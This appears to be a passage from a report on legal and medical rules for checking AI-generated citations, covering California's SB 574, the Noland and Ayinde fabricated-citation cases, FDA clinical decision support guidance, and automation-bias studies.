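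- For AI-generated material in general, lawyers must take "reasonable steps" to verify its accuracy, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026).
- For citations in court papers, an attorney responsible for the filing must have personally read and verified them, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026).

A verifier's report might count as a reasonable step for an internal memo, but it cannot replace reading the cases cited in a brief. Shortly before the final vote, legislators changed "the attorney responsible" to "an attorney responsible", apparently so that one attorney on a team can read the cases for the others. California also requires lawyers to disclose AI use in court filings, as Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* notes, while New York does not.

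Courts rarely ban AI outright. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court rules and decisions lists 224 entries that require disclosure or verification and six that prohibit AI. Judges also punish bad citations without asking where they came from. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found systematically defective case citations in one filing, and an Arizona court struck an apparently false quotation from another. Neither court attributed the errors to AI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*.

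Courts have also started to regulate their own use of AI. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) covers generative AI in the state's courts from September 2025. According to the Missoula Current, that rule and a companion standard for judges deciding cases require users to review AI output and correct errors such as fake citations. A clerk who uses a model to verify the citations in a brief must therefore check the model's output too.

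### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

California's wording about personal reading closely follows a sentence in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Sylvia Noland had lost an employment suit, and her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real. The brief cited *Schimmel v. Levin* as discussing the purpose of a rule on summary judgment, but that decision never mentions summary judgment.

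Mostafavi told the court he had written the drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and run them through other AI platforms to check for errors. He admitted he had not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. James Mixon, the managing attorney of the same appeals court, identifies the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he concludes that AI cannot verify AI and that the tools amplified one another's fabrications.

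*Noland* does not fully support that conclusion. It is better evidence against relying on a check with an unknown catch rate. It is unclear what Mostafavi asked the tools to look for, or whether they could open the decisions. A model that only proofreads a brief would probably miss a fluent quotation that does not appear in the real case it cites. Looking up the case names would also have passed most of these citations, but searching each decision for the quoted words should have flagged nearly all of them. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations when Liu and colleagues gave it search tools.

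Mostafavi also argued that his legal points were sound because cases he had not cited supported them. The court disagreed, and it rejected the excuse in any event because finding support for an argument is the lawyer's job. So a verifier that searches a whole library and reports that a claim is true would not have protected him.

The court ordered Noland's lawyer to pay its clerk $10,000, give Noland a copy of the opinion, and certify that he had done so. It also had a copy sent to the State Bar. The judges called the sum conservative and took into account the lawyer's remorse and his statement that he had not meant to mislead anyone. They could have dismissed the appeal, but nothing suggested that Noland knew about the fabrications, so they decided it on the merits, and she lost. Other judges have gone further. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded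 the lawyers responsible for fabricated citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

The court in *Noland* denied the defendants' request for attorney's fees for two reasons. Their lawyers had not told the court about the fabrications, and seem to have learned of them only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself. They had also submitted no sworn statement of the fees. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* gives only the first reason. It also reports that the court refused costs, but the judgment awards the defendants their ordinary appellate costs.

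LawSites suggests this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect an opponent's fake citations. The court did not announce such a duty, but a lawyer who wants to recover fees now has a practical reason to run a verifier on the other side's brief.

### A ruling from England

The High Court in London reached a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. In the bank case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it.

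The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments or the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings.

The English rule is more specific than New York's because it requires lawyers to check citations against an authoritative source. A model's approval does not count as one, even if the model is right. A verifier lets the lawyer comply if it fetches the judgment from the National Archives and shows the lawyer the passage.

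### What the FDA expects of clinical software

Doctors have a general duty of care under malpractice law and the rules of their licensing boards. The most detailed American text on checking a computer's advice is in the law on medical devices. Under a federal statute, software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments, it must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

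The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these conditions. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers:

- identify the underlying sources, for example a guideline with its date or version;
- describe the data in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether they fit the patient;
- summarise the studies that tested the software's recommendations;
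- point out missing or unexpected information about the patient;
- put the details that matter most for the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader.

Suppose a program recommends 5 mg of the invented drug A for an 80-year-old patient and cites the trial in which patients over 75 received 2.5 mg. The doctor has a fair chance of noticing the error if the program links to the dosing table, but if it only shows a "citation verified" label, she has nothing to review and may think she doesn't need to check.

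The four conditions are law, but the FDA's recommendations are not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth condition in another way. The conditions and the recommendations both concern what the maker intends the software to do and don't specify how many citations a doctor should read, so a program could qualify even if few doctors opened its sources.

The FDA does not accept that a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition and remains a regulated device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA left "time-critical" undefined. Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products under separate policies.

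### What medical journals ask of authors

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Under these, authors should disclose their use of AI tools and may not list a chatbot as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The human authors must review the tool's output and make sure quotations and references are properly attributed. A journal that adopts the recommendations can reject a paper that does not follow them, though they are not law.

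Peng and Feng, for example, disclosed that they used OpenAI Codex for drafting and bibliographic checks, among other tasks, and stated that this does not replace their own appraisal of their sources. Under that arrangement, authors can use a verifier, but they cannot blame it if a reference turns out to be false.

### Whether people still look after a check

All these rules rely on a person to look at the source. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people open fewer citations after a model has approved them. Peng and Feng hypothesize, without data, that when checking takes a lot of effort, citations may act as a "stopping cue", so that readers who see one look no further. An approval mark beside the citation could plausibly strengthen the effect.

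The closest evidence comes from diagnostic trials. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

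Explanations may not do much to help clinicians catch a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without help. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

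These results may overstate the problem for citations. A doctor can find out whether an article contains a sentence by reading the article, whereas a highlighted patch on an X-ray still needs interpretation. But the clinicians in both trials had the image in front of them, while checking a citation means opening another document, which is easier to skip.

The FDA has the same concern, which it calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A doctor who doesn't open a misattributed citation because the verifier didn't flag it makes the second kind of error. The FDA cites only one source, a 2004 aerospace conference paper, for its view that urgency makes the bias worse.

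Even a modest loss of attention could cancel the benefit of a verifier. Suppose a brief has five wrong page numbers, and a lawyer working alone would notice 90% of them, or 4.5 on average. A verifier flags three of the five, and the lawyer confirms all three. If the approval marks make her less careful, so that she notices only 60% of the other two, she finds 4.2 on average, fewer than she would have found alone. To do as well as she would without the tool, she has to notice at least 75% of the errors that the verifier approved.

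These percentages are invented. Researchers could measure the real ones by giving lawyers the same brief with planted errors, showing approval marks to half the lawyers, and recording which cases they all open and which errors they find.

### Screening, ordering and replacing human review

The case for automated checking is strongest for people who did not write the citations. When a filer skips the check, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it. Liu and colleagues show from a series of rulings that courts consider these groups badly placed to do so. They also expect this work to grow even if models make fewer errors, because cheaper drafting will probably lead to more filings. In *Noland*, the appeals judges had to search for the fabricated cases themselves and then research the law without the appellant's help.

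People without lawyers have the most to gain from a verifier, and even an imperfect one is an improvement for someone who would otherwise check nothing. Courts recognise that AI could help these litigants present a case, but Liu and colleagues note that many do not know that a model can invent decisions, and that they lack the commercial databases needed to check. Sanctions vary between courts and come only after the damage is done.

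The argument against using a verifier is that a wrong approval can end a search that would have found the error. Mostafavi could have opened every decision he cited. How serious this risk is depends largely on what the verifier replaces.

In screening, a person reads the flagged citations in a document that someone else is responsible for. In ordering, the responsible person intends to read every citation, and the verifier puts the most suspicious first. In replacing, the responsible person reads only the flagged citations and files or acts on the rest without reading them.

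The earlier example of 100 pinpoint citations shows the difference. Five are wrong, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning flags about 15, including three of the wrong ones. The table assumes that the reader recognises every wrong page on opening it.

| Role | Citations the person reads | Wrong pages found | Found by reading as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The 15 flagged | 3.0 | 0.8 |
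| Ordering, with time for half | The 15 flagged and 35 others | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Ordering, with time for all | All 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Replacing | The 15 flagged | 3.0 | 0.8 |

Screening and replacing involve the same reading and find the same errors. A clerk who screens has not vouched for the other 85 citations, which remain the filer's responsibility, but replacing sends two wrong pages to court under the lawyer's signature. California's new statute prohibits replacing for court papers, and the English decision leaves little room for it.

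Using the model only to order the lawyer's reading fits the rules best, since she still reads every case. It also saves the least time, and it works only if she stays careful to the end of the list. Software could help by hiding the model's approvals until she has recorded her own judgement, while still showing its flags, which give her a reason to look harder.

In medicine, a journal editor can use a verifier to screen a guideline. Med-V1 reports such a screening, in which annotators confirmed 32 errors in 100 flagged citations. A doctor who consults a chatbot between patients is more likely to let it replace her own reading, because she has little time and no opponent or judge will check the citation after her. For her, ordering could mean that the software shows the passage supporting the dose before the background claims.

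A person without a lawyer can act on a flag without access to the source, by dropping the citation or asking a law librarian to look it up. Leaving out page numbers to avoid wrong ones is a poor alternative, because a federal court in Ohio has warned that it will disregard case citations that lack them, according to Liu and colleagues. An approval is harder to use, because Rule 11 still requires the person to make a reasonable inquiry and the decision may be behind a paywall.
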